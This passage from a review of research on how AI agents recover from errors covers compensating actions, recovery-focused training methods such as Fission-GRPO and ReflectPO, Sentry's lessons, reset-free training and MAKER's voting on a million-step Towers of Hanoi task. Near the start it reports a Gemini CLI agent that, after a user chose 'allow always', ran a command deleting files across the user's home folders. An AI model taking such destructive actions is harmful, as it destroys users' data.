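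The absence of compensating actions is easier to interpret, because it doesn't depend on what users chose to report. None of the 38 systems in practical use could compensate for an agent's effects on outside services. Langflow and Letta could clean up after their own internal operations only. Three of the research systems had tested compensation on benchmarks, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using it in practice. Hapuarachchi co-wrote one of the research systems in the review.

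Developers instead rely on preventing harmful actions, often by having the agent ask the user for approval. That works only if the user considers each request. One Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" to get past a stuck installation, and the agent then ran a command that deletes files across the user's home folders.

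## Training agents to recover, and dividing tasks so that errors do not spread

Suppose the boat company trains its agent on records of employees moving bookings, and keeps only the records without mistakes. Every example then shows a correct command followed by "updated", so the agent never sees an employee find a wrong date, trace the bookings that copied it and correct them all. After the slip at booking 9, the agent is in a situation its training never covered. DAgger was meant to fix this weakness of behaviour cloning.

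Small models repair few of their own errors. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had Qwen3-8B attempt two sets of tool-use tasks and used GPT-5.6 Terra to find its mistakes. About 84% of the runs contained at least one mistake, and Qwen3-8B later repaired only 19% of the faulty steps.

### Longer demonstrations

A successful run can still contain mistakes. The agent that delivered the hot tomato made several, so a record of its run would show both the mistakes and the repair. Developers lose such examples if they keep only flawless runs, or only the beginnings of long runs.

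Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, measured the effect of training an agent on only the beginnings of runs. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate completed command-line runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, varying only how much of each run they used. Each trained model then attempted every Terminal-Bench task eight times. The researchers sorted the successful attempts by whether the failure they were looking for had occurred during the attempt.

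| Tokens used from each run | Successes without the failure | Successes after repairing it | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 17 | 61 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 25 | 72 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 29 | 82 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 27 | 83 | 51 hours |

Every model made the same number of attempts, so the third column suggests that longer demonstrations helped the model turn more failures into successes. The model also succeeded more often without the failure occurring at all, so the extra text improved its work in general and not only its repairs. In the test, the trained model repaired its own errors, although the errors in its training data were DeepSeek's.

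The benefit stopped at about 12,000 tokens. At 16,000, successful attempts also averaged 12.7 steps instead of 10.8. Dang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agent kept working when it no longer needed to. They got more from the long runs by training on the beginnings first, then adding only the continuations to which the model already assigned the highest probability. This raised the number of successful attempts at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126.

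### Turning failed tool calls into practice

Demonstrations contain only the demonstrator's errors. In reinforcement learning, the model acts for itself and training rewards good results, so the model at least encounters its own errors. A common method called GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and compares the scores. Attempt $i$, with score $R_i$, gets the value

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

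where $\mu$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. This discourages a failed call but gives no example of what to do after one. If all the attempts get the same low score, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, turn each failed call into a new training case. At the boat company, their method would work like this:

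1. The model attempts to move booking 9 several times, and ordinary GRPO training uses the scores.
2. A program compares each attempt with the correct call, which the researchers have on file. One attempt contains 21 June instead of 12 June, so the program sets it aside.
3. A second model, the error simulator, reads both calls and writes a message such as "Date does not match the requested sailing". If the call is badly formatted, the program uses a standard message instead.
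4. The model receives the original request, its own failed call and the message. From there it makes a new group of attempts, so one failure splits into several chances to practise the repair.
5. Training compares the scores within this new group and makes the better repairs more likely.

The method uses the most recent failures first, so the model practises on the kinds of errors it currently makes. A fixed collection of errors would go out of date as the model improved.

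The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 630 examples and tested them on BFCL v4 Multi-Turn, where agents use tools to carry out a series of requests and can retry after an error message. The fourth column shows the best of the other reinforcement learning methods they tried for each model.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Best other method | Fission-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.8% | 17.1% | 16.1% | 20.4% |
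| Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 36.4% | 38.8% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.8% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 46.8% |

Ordinary GRPO improved Qwen3-8B by 14 points over the untrained model, and the new method added another four. Much of that further gain came from better recovery. The share of tasks completed after at least one error rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, while the share completed without any error rose by 1.75 points.

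With the same number of training updates for both methods, Fission-GRPO still led by 5.0 points in one comparison and 2.4 in another, so the extra practice alone doesn't explain the gain. When every error message was the same generic one, Qwen3-8B scored 44.0%, so specific messages account for more than half of the four-point gain. Chance can noticeably affect differences this small. Ordinary GRPO, for instance, scored two points lower with 432 updates than with 312.

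The simulated messages also make practice easier than real work. A real booking tool would have accepted 21 June without complaint. Fission-GRPO returns an error message instead, so it trains the model to respond to such messages but not to notice a mistake without one. One message that Zhang and colleagues present as not revealing the answer even names the value that the tool expects. Because training uses no live environment, the failed call never changes anything, so the model gets no practice in undoing damage.

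### Resuming from a wrong turn

Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, trains the agent in an environment that still contains the effects of its mistakes. The agent attempts each task several times, and the system saves a snapshot of the environment after each step. It then looks for attempts that began identically but diverged and ended with different scores, and for attempts in which the agent looped. A stronger model reads the relevant steps and writes a hint about what to reconsider. The system restores a snapshot from after the wrong turn, inserts the hint, and lets the agent continue.

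The system removes the hint before updating the model's weights, so the model learns to make the repair without being prompted. Training rewards a repair according to how much it improved on the original attempt's score.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, a user wanted a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent converted this to $2,857.14 but, in the same step, set the limit to $20,000. The tool accepted the value, and nothing in its reply indicated an error. The agent then reread its command, found that it had used the wrong currency, and corrected the limit.

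ReflectPO made such repairs only slightly more common. The share of faulty steps that Qwen3-8B repaired was 2.5 percentage points higher than with Reinforce++, an ordinary reinforcement learning method. The overall score on the two benchmarks rose more, from 41.3% to 45.4%. About half of that gain came from crediting individual actions more precisely, and the rest came after the researchers added the recovery runs.

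Li and Cai also trained models with Fission-GRPO, and got weaker results than its developers had. Qwen3-8B improved from 39.6% to 42.0%, but Qwen3-4B fell from 33.2% to 32.0%. Li and Cai used different training data and a different mix of benchmarks, and researchers may tune a competing method less carefully than their own. Still, Fission-GRPO is not yet a dependable way to teach recovery, because its benefit did not carry over to Qwen3-4B in the new setting.

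Bu and colleagues synthesized recovery trajectories for agents that operate computers through the screen. ReTerm creates recovery data for command-line agents by having a model continue from its own failed sessions. ReTerm and ReflectPO both require an environment that researchers can restore, so they suit simulated applications better than live services.

### Lessons supplied after a failure

An agent can also learn from past failures without changes to its weights. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's last five steps for invalid actions, repetition and claims that the observations don't support. If an action is invalid, Sentry asks the agent for a valid one. For the other failures, it searches a list of lessons from earlier repairs and shows the agent at most five that match. It then monitors the next ten steps and adds a new lesson only if the agent seems to have recovered.

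The agent sees no lessons while its work is going well. To test whether withholding them matters, the researchers built a list of lessons from 50 tasks and tested Qwen3.5-9B on 50 others. Scores range from 0 to 1, measuring how well a purchase matches the request in WebShop and how much of a website task the agent completed in Mind2Web Replay.

| Help the agent received | WebShop | Mind2Web Replay |
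|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Detection and general advice, without lessons | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Matching lessons after a failure | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| The same, plus the full list at all times | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Matching lessons, with new ones added during the test | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Showing the full list at all times lowered both scores, although the agent still received the matching lessons after a failure. In the study by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, agents also did worse when they stored guidance and reused it in later tasks. A lesson such as "broaden the search if it finds nothing" is useful only when a search has found nothing, and an agent that always sees it may apply it at the wrong time.

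In another experiment, where the errors were the agent's own, the researchers copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry was about to offer a lesson or advice. One copy received the help and the other continued alone. The agents recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with help and 33.5% without it. Sentry's own model judged these recoveries, and people agreed with its judgments about 82% of the time. On the final scores, which don't depend on that model, the copy with help did better in 74 pairs and worse in 25, and the rest were tied.

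These results look much better than those of Vasudev and colleagues, whose interventions often did harm. One reason may be that Sentry checks whether the agent needs help. Without that check, the agent's WebShop score with Sentry fell to 0.14, below the 0.17 it scored alone on the same tasks. Another may be that Qwen3.5-9B fails most of these tasks, so an intervention has few successes to ruin. Ji and colleagues also found that Sentry beat competing systems when the agent used GPT-OSS-120B, but they didn't test the strongest current models.

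Sentry increased token use by 54%. It would also have little time to catch the slip at booking 9, because the wrong command would leave its five-step window before the agent reached booking 15.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) stores lessons in adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. Adapters learned from mistakes on three GAIA tasks raised the success rate on a stream of 165 GAIA tasks from 36.4% to 52.7%. Adapters take up no room in the history, but Sentry's lessons are much easier for a person to read and correct.

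### Sessions without resets

If training resets the environment after every task, a wrong row that an agent leaves in a database can't hurt its performance on the next task, so the agent has no incentive to learn to clean up.

According to Voss (2026), *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, by Romain Froger and colleagues, studies agents that carry their history, memory and files from one task to the next. Froger and colleagues turned GAIA2, a test for assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, into sequences of tasks without resets. Agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable on these sequences. The researchers then trained agents on whole sequences, so that the effects of an early action could influence the reward for later tasks. This made the agents more reliable, even on kinds of tasks they had not trained on. Voss's summary gives no figures for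 how far reliability fell or how much of it the training restored, so it supports only the direction of the results.

*CRONOS* (2026) studied robots that move objects, which differ in many ways from agents that use software. It compared training that reset the scene often with training that ran four times as long between resets. The two methods did about equally well on the first task in a sequence. On the second task, the OpenVLA model succeeded 40% of the time after training with fewer resets and 26% after training with frequent ones, and the relative gap was wider by the fourth task.

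Resets can also be impractical. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), agents train on phones that take several minutes to restore completely, so the system usually returns to the home screen between tasks instead. Files and copied text can be left over from earlier tasks, and nothing done on the phone can undo a social media post. The researchers hope that practice in these conditions will make the agents more robust, but they still restore the phones fully on occasion.

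Keeping the environment can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) found that research agents benefited from keeping their earlier work, most of all when they had little time or computing power for each task. Agents that started afresh partly caught up when they had more time or computing power. The paper also warns that a wrong assumption left in a workspace can affect several later tasks, and that agents sometimes applied an old lesson where it no longer held.

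### Voting on a million small steps

The opposite strategy is to stop errors before they reach the next step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues describe MAKER, a system that used this strategy to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

MAKER calls a language model afresh for every move. The model receives a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It gets no other history, so earlier mistakes can't lower its accuracy through self-conditioning. But it also can't detect that an earlier move was wrong, because it has no record of how the disks reached their position, so each move has to be right before the system passes it on.

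To decide a move, MAKER collects independent replies until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins with $w$ votes against it, it has $w+k$ votes. Swapping every vote in that sequence gives one in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence is more probable than the second by a factor of

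$$\frac{p^{w+k}(1-p)^w}{p^w(1-p)^{w+k}} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$$

This factor doesn't depend on $w$, so it gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. The chance of deciding one step correctly is then

$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

and the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$P_{\text{task}} = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

The table applies these formulas to a million steps with votes that are right 99% of the time.

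| Lead required | Steps decided wrongly | Chance that all million steps are right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Requiring a lead of four votes instead of three takes about a third more votes and raises the chance of success from 36% to 99%. Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead of only one more vote.

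Meyerson and colleagues ran MAKER with GPT-4.1 mini, which made roughly one error in a thousand moves, and accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They report one full run, which shows that an error-free run is possible but not how often one would occur.

The steps have to be small because the votes must match. If each vote covered 100 moves, two correct replies would have to agree on all 100. At 99% accuracy per move, the whole task would then cost about 2.7 times as much as with one move per vote, by the paper's cost formula. With 1,000 moves per vote, it would cost about 23,000 times as much.

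### When voting works

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every step is about equally easy. Suppose the model gets a particular move wrong 60% of the time, always in the same way. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right one wins only 23% of the time, and with a lead of four, only 16%. Requiring a larger lead therefore makes the outcome worse. A single move like this among a million would probably ruin the run.

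Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce this risk. When GPT-4.1 mini attempted the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. During the full run, however, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, which would be extremely unlikely if every move had the same low error rate. The researchers had found that very long or badly formatted replies were often wrong, and that accepting them led to more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. MAKER therefore discards such replies and queries the model again.

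Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Correct answers for a given Hanoi move are identical, but two correct e-mails or bug fixes may share hardly any text. The paper suggests using a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model could also make mistakes.

Someone also has to know how to divide the task. In this experiment, the researchers supplied the strategy and defined a step as one move. A software project doesn't start with a list of steps, and a programmer may learn the next step only from the result of the last one. Each call must also receive all the information it needs. *LEAD* (2026) tests models on isolated steps in the Towers of Hanoi and in a puzzle with sliding and jumping pieces, where each step requires only the current position. At the boat company, the call for booking 14 would also need the row for booking 9, and whoever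 divided the task would have to know that.

The company's task otherwise suits voting quite well, since the list already divides it into 40 bookings and a program can easily compare two dates. If each vote is 99% accurate, requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance of getting all 40 bookings right from 67% to 99.6%, and would take about 82 calls. Voting would almost certainly correct the date if the agent swapped the digits at booking 9 by chance, but not if a smudge on the list made 12 June look like 21 June, because most of the votes would then be for the wrong date.

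Finally, the vote has to come before the action. In the Towers of Hanoi, a wrong reply wastes only one model call, because no disk moves until the vote is over. A harness for the booking agent would likewise have to collect the proposed commands, choose the winner, and send it once.
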